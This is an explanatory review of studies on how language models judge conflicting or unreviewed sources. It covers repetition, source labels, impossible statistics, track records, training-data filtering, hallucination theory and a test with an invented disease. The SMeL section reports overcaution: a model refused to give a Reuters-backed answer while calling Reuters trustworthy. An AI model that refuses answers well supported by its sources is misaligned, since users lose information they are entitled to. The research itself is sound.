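When sources disagree, a language model has to choose between them, as a crowd rater does. Researchers can study how it chooses by writing the documents themselves, attaching a source to each and changing one detail at a time. They mostly use invented facts, because the model could otherwise answer from its training data and ignore the documents.

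### Government first, individuals last

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, all released in 2024 or 2025. Each question came with two tables about the same fictional person, building or other entity, identical except for one value. One table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as October 1986 and the other as August 1987, and the model had to pick one. The researchers built 7,440 pairs of tables and attributed them to invented sources, such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" or a social media user with a random name.

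They measured how much the sources changed the model's answer:

preference = P(A with sources shown) − P(A with no sources shown)

Here P(A) is the probability that the model gives the value in table A. If that probability is 50 percent without sources, and 70 percent when table A is attributed to a government office and table B to a social media user, the model's preference for the government office is 20 percentage points. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, because many models favour a table for its position, and averaged the preference over all the pairs.

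The models largely agreed in ranking government sources first, newspapers second, and named people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. This ranking is a reasonable default when nothing else is known about a source, although Schuster and colleagues point out that no ranking is right in every context. For example, in a 1951 study, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

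Every model also preferred a table with any source, even an unknown username, to one marked "No source available". That preference is harder to justify, since a random username is very weak evidence. The models may have been reacting partly to the label itself. When the researchers left out the source line instead, attributing a table to an individual made only some models more likely to prefer it.

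All the models also tended to favour more popular sources, preferring a newspaper with a circulation of 25,000 to 600,000 over one with 100 to 5,000, and a social media user with at least 1,000 followers over one with fewer than 100. To check that the models weren't just favouring larger numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure "Article ID", and the preference disappeared. A large newspaper may well employ more people to check its stories, so its circulation is at least weak evidence of scrutiny. A follower count is much weaker evidence, because people can follow an account without checking anything it posts.

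The prompts gave no way to tell which value was right, so "Can't be answered" would have been a sensible reply. When the researchers offered it as a third option, eight of the 13 models gave it less than 10 percent of the probability. Adding sources changed that share only slightly for most models, and the ranking of sources stayed almost the same.

### One weak source, shown twice

Repetition easily overturned the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a social media user's table, then showed the user's table again under the same username. The second copy contained no new information, but it moved the average preference by 30 points, and all 13 models then favoured the user.

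Another test had two different users who agreed. When each user had a separate table, the shift was 34 points, only slightly more than when one user's table was repeated. When both usernames appeared above a single table, the shift was 6 points, and the models still favored the government source. Both versions contain the same evidence, two accounts supporting one value, but the first shows the table twice. The models were therefore mostly responding to repeated text rather than to the number of sources.

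Probability theory recommends nearly the opposite, which is to ignore copies and count independent agreement. A search that returned the same stub twice would raise these models' confidence in the hamlet's population figure much more than a stub listing two people who had separately consulted the census.

Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and not to be influenced by "simple repetition" weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model went back to its original ranking.

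The researchers then tried training. They took Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study, and trained a copy of it (the student) to imitate the original (the teacher), using 1,500 conflicting pairs attributed to newspapers and named people. The training minimised

0.2 × D(teacher without repeat, student without repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repeat, student with repeat)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student if a repeated table moves its answer away from what the teacher would have said without the repeat. A short final round used the first term alone.

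The researchers tested the student on government and social media sources, which its training hadn't included, and added an instruction to consider credibility. When the choice was between a government table and one with no source, the pull of repetition fell by 79 percent, from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the student kept 72.5 percent of the teacher's preference for the government. When the alternative was a social media user, the pull fell from 33.2 points to 7.2 and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1, enough to keep the government narrowly ahead on average.

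These figures come from one small model and depend partly on the added instruction. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would also have worked in this simple setting. Copies on the open web are rarely identical, so they are a problem for retrieval algorithms as well as for models. A student model that has learned to ignore matching tables could also ignore two independent sources that happen to present a fact in the same way.

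### A bad source with nothing to contradict it

A claim that few people have checked often has no competing claim to compare it with. If only one stub article gives a hamlet's population, for example, a model reading it must decide whether to believe that figure, not which of two figures to prefer. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) compared these two situations and found that models did far worse when there was only one source.

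The Synthetic Media Literacy Test uses documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. GPT-4o wrote them in styles ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the *New York Times* to the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site and rambling pages with no source. In one example, an encyclopedia article gives a disability institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a short story recalls it as $9.5 billion. Each document has a web address and appears among irrelevant pages, as it might in a real search.

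The test has three tasks, and in each the model is instructed to discard untrustworthy sources. In the first, the model sees a single untrustworthy document that answers a question, and should reply that it doesn't know. In the second, a trustworthy source and an untrustworthy one give different answers, and the model should give the trustworthy source's answer. In the third, the model writes a factual summary based on a trustworthy source and an untrustworthy one, each with its own facts, and should leave out the untrustworthy source's facts.

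The table gives the error rates when the bad source was fan fiction and the good one, if any, was Britannica.

| Model | Fan fiction alone | Contradicted by Britannica | Summary with Britannica |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always rejected the short story's figure when an encyclopedia contradicted it, but almost never rejected it when nothing did. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that models do recognise differences in quality but have trouble not copying what is in front of them. The tasks also require different judgements. A model choosing between two sources only has to rank them, and any sensible ranking puts fan fiction below Britannica. To reject a lone source, it needs a minimum standard of reliability for believing a source at all,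 and it has to give up the only answer available.

The summaries fit this explanation. The good source didn't contradict the bad source's fact there either, because it covered something else, and o3's error rate rose from about 3 percent to 49 percent. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on this task, sometimes failed to apply warnings from its own reasoning. In one case, its early reasoning included a warning that a fan fiction story wasn't a factual source and needed corroboration. The model found none, but its final summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story.

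The lone-source task only rewards models for rejecting the source. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would score perfectly, while one that gave the figure and said it came from fan fiction would fail, even though its user would be well informed. A developer who trained a model to pass this task might produce one that also refuses to give the hamlet's population. A fairer test would include lone sources that are obscure but probably right, and count refusals to use them as errors.

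The test did show some excessive caution. Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a trivial invented detail such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to give the Reuters answer in 24 percent of cases, nearly always because it replied "I don't know" (22 percent of all cases). When asked to explain one of these refusals, it said the Reuters article was more trustworthy, but it still didn't use it.

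All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and later ones may do better. Size alone didn't help much within a model family. Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights was hardly better than the version with 4 billion. Models that reason at length before answering were generally much better at choosing between contradictory sources, but on the other two tasks only Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly stood out.

### Impossible statistics

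A model can also judge a claim by its content. It can reject a number that can't be right even if nobody else has checked it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models do this when several sources disagree. They used three Claude 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), Qwen3 32B, OLMo 3.1 Think and GPT-5.4.

Each trial was a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of the same quantity. In one scenario, an analyst puts a company's customer retention at 49 percent, while the other three sources say 80, 82 and 85. The researchers presented the analyst's figure in four ways: with no support, with a plausible description of a method based on 2,400 customer accounts, with that description and a believable margin of error of plus or minus 3 points, or with that description and an impossible margin of plus or minus 0.03 points. The margin for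 2,400 accounts should be about 2 points, and reducing it to 0.03 would take millions of accounts.

The researchers scored the analyst's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

The score is 0 if the model adopts the others' average and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. In the retention example, the others average 82.3 percent, so an estimate of 60 percent scores 0.67.

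When the analyst was the only dissenter, adding valid statistics to the method description increased this influence further. Impossible statistics produced about 74 percent of that increase. For example, if the description alone scored 0.50 and valid statistics raised the score to 0.60, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.57. The impossible statistics should have added nothing, and could reasonably have made the analyst less credible.

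The models gave too much weight to impossible results only when the analyst described a sensible method for getting them. When the method made no sense for the task, the jargon had hardly more influence than a bare claim.

When the researchers showed a model only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review, it often identified the flaw. Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect such errors but don't use that ability when combining sources. Their results support this less consistently across scenarios than the 74 percent figure suggests. The table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged over different patterns of agreement.

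| Scenario and flaw | Flaw identified in review | Influence, method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer retention: margin of error far too small | 100% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Advertising returns: p-value below the possible minimum | 7% | 77% | 87% | 88% |
| Disease prevalence: correlation too high for the data | 97% | 76% | 84% | 88% |

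For customer retention, the impossible margin gave the analyst no extra influence, which is how a careful reader would treat it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. For advertising, Sonnet rarely identified the flaw even when asked to look for it, so its failure there came mostly from a lack of knowledge. Only the disease scenario clearly shows a model crediting a statistic it could identify as wrong. In that scenario, the impossible correlation of 0.97 gave the analyst slightly more influence than the valid correlation of 0.71.

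The models' written reasoning shows the gap more directly. Sonnet questioned the impossible margin in 29 percent of its retention answers but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those. In one public health case, Opus wrote that a correlation of 0.97 "could reflect overfitting", then cited the same figure as a reason to give the source the most weight.

Pradhan and Goley also examined the two open-weight models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. A probe trained on one scenario could tell sensible methods from senseless ones in another, scoring 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe for valid and invalid numbers scored only 0.52 and 0.56 when the model was combining four sources. When the model saw the claim alone, probes separated the two kinds of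 number much better (0.87 and 0.88), although those averages also count probes that got the labels backwards as successes. The models may still encode the difference while combining sources, in a form the probes couldn't read, but the result suggests that they don't simply detect the invalid number and then use it anyway.

This is a particular risk with unreviewed preprints and professional-looking blog posts. They often describe their methods in the same terms as refereed papers, but no referee has had a chance to catch a wrong number in them.

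### Knowing which source is better, and acting on it

Track records test the same gap more simply, because using them takes no statistical knowledge. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote 500 fictional scenarios for *What Counts as Evidence?* and gave them to 13 newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. In a typical scenario, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. The text lists eight earlier reports from each observer and what later checks found. One observer was right seven times and the other four.

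The researchers then swapped the two observers' records and changed nothing else in the scenario. They measured how much more often the model chose an observer's answer when that observer had the better record. A model whose choices are unaffected by track records scores 0 points, and one that always chooses the answer from the observer with the better record scores 100. In separate conversations, they asked the model which observer had been right more often.

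Nearly all the stronger models could answer that question, but they differed enormously in how much they used the answer. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B identified the better observer 99.5 percent of the time, yet swapping the records changed its choices by 0.0 points. GPT-6 Sol identified the better observer every time and changed its choice every time the records were swapped, for a score of 100. GPT-5.4 (6.3 points), Claude Opus 4.7 (33.0), Grok 4.3 (73.0) and Kimi-K2.6 (88.3) fell between them, though each identified the better observer almost 99 percent of the time or more.

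Zhang and colleagues don't treat either answer as correct, because the scenarios leave the truth open. But if the two reports are otherwise equally good, a model forced to choose should pick the observer with the better record, even after shrinkage. If observers of this kind start with an imaginary record of six right and four wrong, as in the earlier example, a record of seven right out of eight gives an estimated reliability of 72 percent, and four out of eight gives 56 percent. The better observer's answer is then about 68 percent likely to be right. The model should choose that answer every time but not state it with full confidence, and a forced choice can't show how confident the model is.

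The recognition scores also overstate how well some models compare the records, because they cover only cases where the records differed. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, Qwen3.8-27B correctly called them equal 0.3 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 4.3 percent, compared with 99 percent for GPT-6 Sol. Mistakes in comparing the records don't explain the gap, however, because the effects of the swap barely changed when Zhang and colleagues counted only the scenarios in which a model had correctly identified the better observer under both arrangements.

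Some models that ignored the track records responded to the order of the evidence, which is much less relevant. Changing that order moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, while swapping the track records moved them by 0.7 points.

### Independent evidence

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models can tell independent evidence from the same evidence repeated. Two messengers pass on the same original observation in one version of a scenario and different observations in another. The number of messages and messengers is the same, so any change in the model's choice comes from whether the evidence is independent. A separate experiment varied independence together with the observers' records and the clarity of the evidence.

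| Model | Swapping track records | Independence, messenger test | Independence, combined experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 20.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.0 | 35.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 42.3 | 0.7 |

(All figures are changes in the model's choices, in percentage points.)

GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether sources were independent and hardly at all to their track records. If a chatbot built on it read ten pages that had copied one unreliable blog, it might correctly treat them as a single source but still believe that source too readily.

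Independence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points in one experiment but only 0.7 in the combined experiment, probably because track records had already settled most of its choices there. Raising both observers' records from four to seven right out of eight moved its choices in that experiment by 94 points, which left little room for other factors to affect them. An influence score therefore describes how a model responds in a particular setting, and a developer can't use it as a fixed weight.

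Repetition alone had little effect on most of these models. When the same messenger repeated the same report, the choices of nine models moved by 7 points or less, while those of Claude Opus 4.7 moved by 17. GPT-6 Sol's choices moved 23 points in the opposite direction from its response to independent evidence, as though the repetition counted against the claim.

That is much better than the 30-point shift that Schuster and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that newer models have overcome the problem. The two experiments have no model in common, and they repeated different things. Zhang and colleagues told the model which original record each message came from, which showed that the second message added nothing. Schuster and colleagues gave their models a whole table twice with a username attached. Web pages are more like the tables, because a page that copies a figure seldom identifies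 the original.

### What instructions can change

Pradhan and Goley tested whether instructions could help when a model recognises good evidence but doesn't use it. They tried three, with the analyst as the only dissenter. Asking the models to think critically about all the sources made little difference. Asking them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent mostly made them more sceptical of valid and impossible statistics alike. The influence of impossible statistics fell by 0.15 for Sonnet and 0.19 for GPT-5.4, but the influence of valid ones fell by 0.17 and 0.15 respectively. Only Opus was clearly selective, with a fall of 0.24 for impossible statistics and 0.05 for valid ones.

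The last instruction told the model to check whether the reported precision fitted the sample size, whether any correlation exceeded what such data allow, and whether the method suited the study, and to give less weight to sources that failed. The researchers meant this as an upper limit on what instructions could achieve, since nobody writing a real prompt would know in advance which flaws to list.

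| Model | Impossible statistics, before | After checklist | Valid statistics, before | After checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

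Pradhan and Goley describe this too as blanket scepticism, because every model that became warier of the impossible statistics also became warier of the valid ones. In Sonnet, the influence of valid evidence fell by 0.30. But their figures are more encouraging than that description, because the gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. In GPT-5.4 it grew from 0.10 to 0.28, while the influence of valid evidence fell by only 0.04. The checklist made the models better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones, but it also shifted their general level of trust, up in three models and down in three. A developer would have to correct that shift to benefit fully from the improvement.

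Zhang and colleagues had more success getting models to use track records, but they tested their instructions on only three Qwen models. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of swapping the sources' track records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B, and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts as a structured list made no clear further difference. Adding a rule to consider past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the timing of events raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. All three models still answered every question correctly when the scenario included a trusted check that settled the matter.

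This result can't show whether the rule causes blanket scepticism, because the models had to choose one of two answers and couldn't reject both. The rule also worked only partly for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, where independence came to matter more but track records still had practically no effect. In another test, without the rule, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B each observer's exact number of correct reports, but these numbers still didn't affect its answers.

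This suggests that attaching a reliability score to a page won't necessarily change a retrieval system's answer. The developer also has to tell the model how to use the score, and then test whether that particular model does so.

### Source labels in place of scrutiny

These four studies varied who made a claim, how often it appeared, how it was presented and how often its source had been right. None varied how many competent people had checked the claim. Circulation and follower counts measure popularity. The web addresses in the SMeL Test identify whole sites, not individual articles. The impossible statistics show whether a model checks claims itself, not how it uses other people's checks.

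Track records come closest, because the text states that somebody verified each observer's earlier reports. But the number of verified reports was always eight, so the experiment can't show whether a model would shrink its estimate for a source with a short record. The new report the model had to judge was unchecked for both observers.

A direct test would keep the claim, the website and the author the same and change only the history of checking. One version of the hamlet's article might have a single editor. Another might have ten more who only fixed punctuation, and a third might have one more who compared the population with the census table. Researchers would ask the model how likely the population figure is to be correct, instead of making it choose between two contradictory articles. On the illustrative numbers used earlier, the model should be about 90 percent confident in the single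 editor's figure. The punctuation fixes should barely change that, while the census comparison should bring it close to certainty. If the model's confidence rose as much with the punctuation fixes as with the census comparison, it would be responding to the number of editors rather than to whether anyone had checked the figure.

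## Training experiments: what a model retains about where a claim came from

When a user asks about the hamlet's population, a model that learned it in training usually lacks even the article's address and title, which a search would have provided. What it retains about the source depends on which details helped it predict text.

Standard training scores a model on the probability it gave to whatever text came next. The penalty, called cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose four web pages give the hamlet's population in the same words. One takes the figure of 27 from the census, and three have copied the same typing error, 72. If the model gives 72 a probability of p and 27 the rest, its loss on these four numbers is

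−3 log p − log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p is 0.75, so a model that fits the text as well as possible assigns the wrong figure three times the probability of the right one. The loss does not depend on whether a figure is true, who wrote it, or whether the three pages copied one another.

The calculation assumes that nothing in the text before the number distinguishes the pages. If the three copies came from sites with a recognisable style, the model could lower its loss by predicting 72 on pages in that style and 27 elsewhere. Training therefore preserves information about sources when that information helps with prediction.

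### Learning more from a reliable source

A model can also learn to absorb more from one source than from another. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024). They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, then further trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on questions about those people. Separate documents defined the aliases. In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "xyz" is the alias for Cleopatra and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source.

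In the first stage, definitions with one tag, the reliable one, always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the training data, and definitions with another tag never did. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers about xyz described a queen. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases. It later answered questions about the new people more accurately if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. The model had predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the tag affected how much it used their content afterwards.

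When the researchers then made each tag right only half the time, the model ignored the tags. When the reliable tag was right 95 percent of the time and the unreliable one wrong 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed the reliable source's few false definitions more than the unreliable source's few true ones. A model that had learned to favour Wikipedia in this way might absorb an unchecked stub too readily because the site's other articles had been reliable.

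The effect first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion weights and was larger in bigger ones. The task required background knowledge that small models may lack, such as the fact that Socrates didn't live in the United Kingdom, so this trend doesn't necessarily mean that bigger models are better judges of sources.

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. If the model had simply learned which source to trust, an unknown source should have scored between the reliable and unreliable ones. The researchers couldn't explain this result, though the model did do better with the reliable tag when they combined the two training stages.

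The model also seemed to keep no record of the tag. Probes of its internal activity could identify which tag had introduced an alias when the alias came first in the definition, but not when the tag came first, as it did in the main experiment. A source can therefore influence what a model learns without leaving a label that the model could later report to a user.

These toy data gave the model an unusually good chance to assess each source. Each tag introduced about 1,000 people in the first stage, with five training questions about each person. If nobody else covers a blog's subjects, a model can't compare the blog's claims with other sources, so it would have little basis for learning whether the blog is reliable.

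### Web addresses as source labels

On the real web, a site's address is the natural equivalent of a tag. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) tested a simplified version with invented biographies. One-eighth of the training text described people whom the model encountered 100 times each. The rest was "junk" drawn from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in the training text. The junk reduced the amount the model stored about the first group by a factor of up to 20. The reduction was only a factor of two when each biography in the first group began with a special marker, which stood in for an address such as wikipedia.org.

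Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can identify sites rich in high-quality knowledge without being told which they are, where "high-quality" means "repeated often enough to learn". By this standard, a carefully checked gazetteer of hamlets would be junk if no other site repeated its facts. The experiment shows that a label can help a model concentrate on learnable text. It didn't test whether the model would favour true text, because all the biographies were invented and the junk was no less accurate than the rest.

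Gao and colleagues, whose site labels reduced the data a model needed by a third, also tried replacing each site's name with a meaningless string. The average score on ten benchmarks stayed at 56.7 percent. The labels evidently helped by marking which documents came from the same site, and a recognisable name like Wikipedia wasn't necessary. Full page addresses, which would distinguish the hamlet's article from every other, raised the score only to 56.8 percent.

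Only one of the ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA, was designed to measure truthfulness. It tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. Site labels raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5 percent. But conventional training on 50 percent more data and training on more strictly filtered data both reached 37.8 percent, so the gain from labels may have little to do with judging sources. A test of common falsehoods also provides little evidence about how models handle errors that appear on one obscure page.

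The label's position affects what a model can report about a claim's source. Gao and colleagues put the label before the text and didn't train the model to predict it, so the model learned what to expect from a site but had no direct training in naming the site behind a claim. In the earlier attempt to make models cite their training documents, the identifiers came after the text, and the model had to produce them.

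*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), a study using artificial languages, found that labels can also make a model worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short passage. A user's one-line question about a hamlet likewise gives a model very little to infer from.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can be wrong about the hamlet even if the article is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) links a model's error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, the researchers expect a base model (one with only the initial text-prediction training) to get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong.

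The argument relies on an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose someone reads birthday statements at random, and 20 percent of those read so far are about people who have come up only once. Then roughly 20 percent of further statements will be about people who haven't come up at all. No pattern connects a person to a birthday, so a model asked about one of these people can only guess the date, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. It could instead say "I don't know", but a base model imitates its training text, so if that text usually gives a date, the model will too.

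The full theorem says that, with at least 99 percent probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that are one-off facts, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration by comparing how often the model and the training text give answers that the model rates above a certain probability.

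If a model with δ = 0 is trained on 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of which appear only once, its minimum error rate is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18 percent. With 1 million statements and the same share appearing once, the minimum falls to 7.7 percent, so the simple 20 percent rule is accurate only for very large collections.

The unavoidable errors are about people missing from the model's training data, not about the one-off facts themselves. The one-offs only indicate how many such people there are. Kalai and Vempala's earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) illustrates this with an idealised model that memorises every training fact. Such a model would recall the hamlet's population correctly, but it still makes errors at about this rate.

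Real models forget much more. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach their full storage capacity, and stored about half as much with 100. These storage experiments, not the theorem, give a reason to doubt a model's memory of a fact that appeared once in its training data.

How often a claim appears is also different from whether anyone has checked it. The theorem assumes that every statement in the training data is true. A birthday that appears in a single obituary may have come from a birth certificate, while hundreds of websites may repeat a birthday that nobody has checked.

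Kalai and colleagues treat false training data as a separate cause of error, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out". An answer from memory can be wrong either because the training data was false or because the model recalled it incorrectly. Suppose 90 percent of claims like the hamlet's population are true, and the model recalls 60 percent of them correctly. If we ignore lucky guesses, only 54 percent of its answers will be right. A model that allowed only for errors in the source would be 90 percent confident, which is much too high.

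The argument applies only to arbitrary facts, which a model has to learn by observation. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts these with systematic facts, which follow from rules. For example, a model could get a sum right without ever having seen it. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the result describes models before developers train them to give better answers, which can include "I don't know".

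In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 true statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false statements the models produced rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. Modern language models that they trained on biographies also produced more false statements as the share of these one-off facts rose.

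### Filtering and repetition as source weights

Developers weight sources whenever they choose training data, even if they never assign a reliability score. Dropping a document gives it a weight of zero, and showing it to the model five times gives it a weight of five. For the four pages about the hamlet, these choices change the best-fitting probability of the correct figure:

| Treatment of the training data | Weight of 27 | Weight of 72 | Probability of 27 |
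| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use all four pages once | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Remove duplicate copies of the error | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Show the census-based page five times | 5 | 3 | 62.5% |
| Filter out the three copying sites | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The last two treatments help only because the developer has favoured the right page. Common filters aren't designed to identify that page. According to Gao and colleagues, some select text that resembles high-quality sites such as Wikipedia, and others use a language model to score qualities such as how educational a document is. Neither method compares claims with evidence. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke found that hoaxes and genuine Wikipedia articles read almost identically. A filter based on style would therefore probably keep both, and it might well drop an accurate but badly written blog.

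Filtering also changes which kinds of site a model learns from, and large sites already have a lot of weight just because they contain so much text. In the filtered collection that Gao and colleagues used, the most frequent 0.2 percent of sites supplied about 42 percent of the text.

Repetition can help even when the developer isn't choosing between true and false claims. Miao and Kearns repeated as little as 5 percent of their training examples and reduced false statements by up to 40 percent without losing accuracy. Repetition made the model overconfident about facts it had learned well, so it produced fewer new and possibly false combinations. But every fact in their training data was true. On the open web, repeating examples without checking them would also reinforce false claims, so the model might invent fewer falsehoods but repeat more of those in its training data.

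### Many copies and many sources

Training data that includes news can contain a lot of repetition before a developer adds any. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) examined 200,000 news articles and found that 18.9 percent were near-copies of an article from another outlet. They consider this a minimum because their sample held only about 28 percent of the collection and so left out many matching articles.

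They then simulated a small model that keeps learning from news. Each lie arrived as one report and ten exact copies. The model absorbed 86 percent of the lies about invented people when it trained on every report, and 83 percent when it accepted each claim only once, at the first report. The difference could be due to chance. This doesn't establish that copies hardly matter in ordinary training, because the system also replayed accepted claims from a memory buffer, so the model could train on a claim many times after accepting it once. In ordinary training, a web page that appears once is not replayed.

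In this system, the choice of which claims to train on mattered more. The researchers used another language model as a judge, which read the reports and decided whether to accept each claim for training. Copies could mislead these judges, as they had misled models in the laboratory tests. Showing Microsoft's phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies reduced the share of copied lies it accepted from 57 to 33 percent, while the share of true claims it accepted fell only from 51 to 50 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of copied lies accepted fell less, from 75 to 65 percent, because it usually accepted a claim even from a single report.

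Requiring two apparently independent reports, with no judge, worked badly. This rule rejected the half of true claims that had only one source, and still accepted 57 percent of the copied lies. The copy-detection software recognised 92 percent of lightly edited copies, but the chance of it missing at least one of ten copies was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 percent, and a missed copy counted as a second source. The rule would always exclude a single-source fact like the hamlet's population, and a liar could raise the chance of acceptance by sending more copies.

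The software recognised none of the copies that language models had reworded, so the rule failed on all of them. Metales and colleagues developed a better test, which checks how many of the names, numbers and other specific details in a report are missing from an earlier one. It identified 91 percent of phi4's rewrites, but only 17 percent of real articles that shared a source, because journalists usually add details.

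Ordinary training may be vulnerable to rewording as well. Allen-Zhu and Li report that models trained on biographies with fixed wording memorised them but could answer almost no questions about them, whereas models trained on varied wording could use the facts. Independent reporters naturally vary their wording, so training could favour well-corroborated claims. But one person with a language model can reword a claim that nobody has checked just as variously. For one of their datasets, Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model write each invented biography 40 times.

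## Tests on live AI search: what a single unreviewed page can do

A new web page can take months to reach a model through training, but an assistant that searches the web can read it as soon as a search engine has found it. Several people have tested how commercial assistants handle such pages by publishing claims that appear nowhere else and then asking the assistants about them. The first tests were one-off demonstrations, which show that a failure can happen but not how often it does.

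### An invented eye disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a condition called bixonimania, which supposedly turned eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. They described it in two posts on the blogging site Medium and two preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an April 2026 report in *Nature*.

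Anyone who read the two preprints carefully would have noticed that they were a joke. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) includes the words "this entire paper is made up" in its results section. *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". Both acknowledge funding from the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation".

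Neither abstract contains such an admission, though, so a system that read only them would have had no plain warning. The abstracts do contain clues that take some knowledge to spot, such as a wavelength for "blue light" of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is actually green to red.

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. The first preprint appeared only on 26 April and the second in May, so these answers probably relied mostly on the blog posts. That they appeared so soon after the posts suggests they came from web search, although Osmanovic Thunström had designed the project to show her students how training data gets into models.

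In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she gave a less alarming account of the chatbots' answers. When she described only the symptoms, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. A doctor might do much the same with a real condition that affected 1 person in 90,000, the prevalence given in the first preprint.

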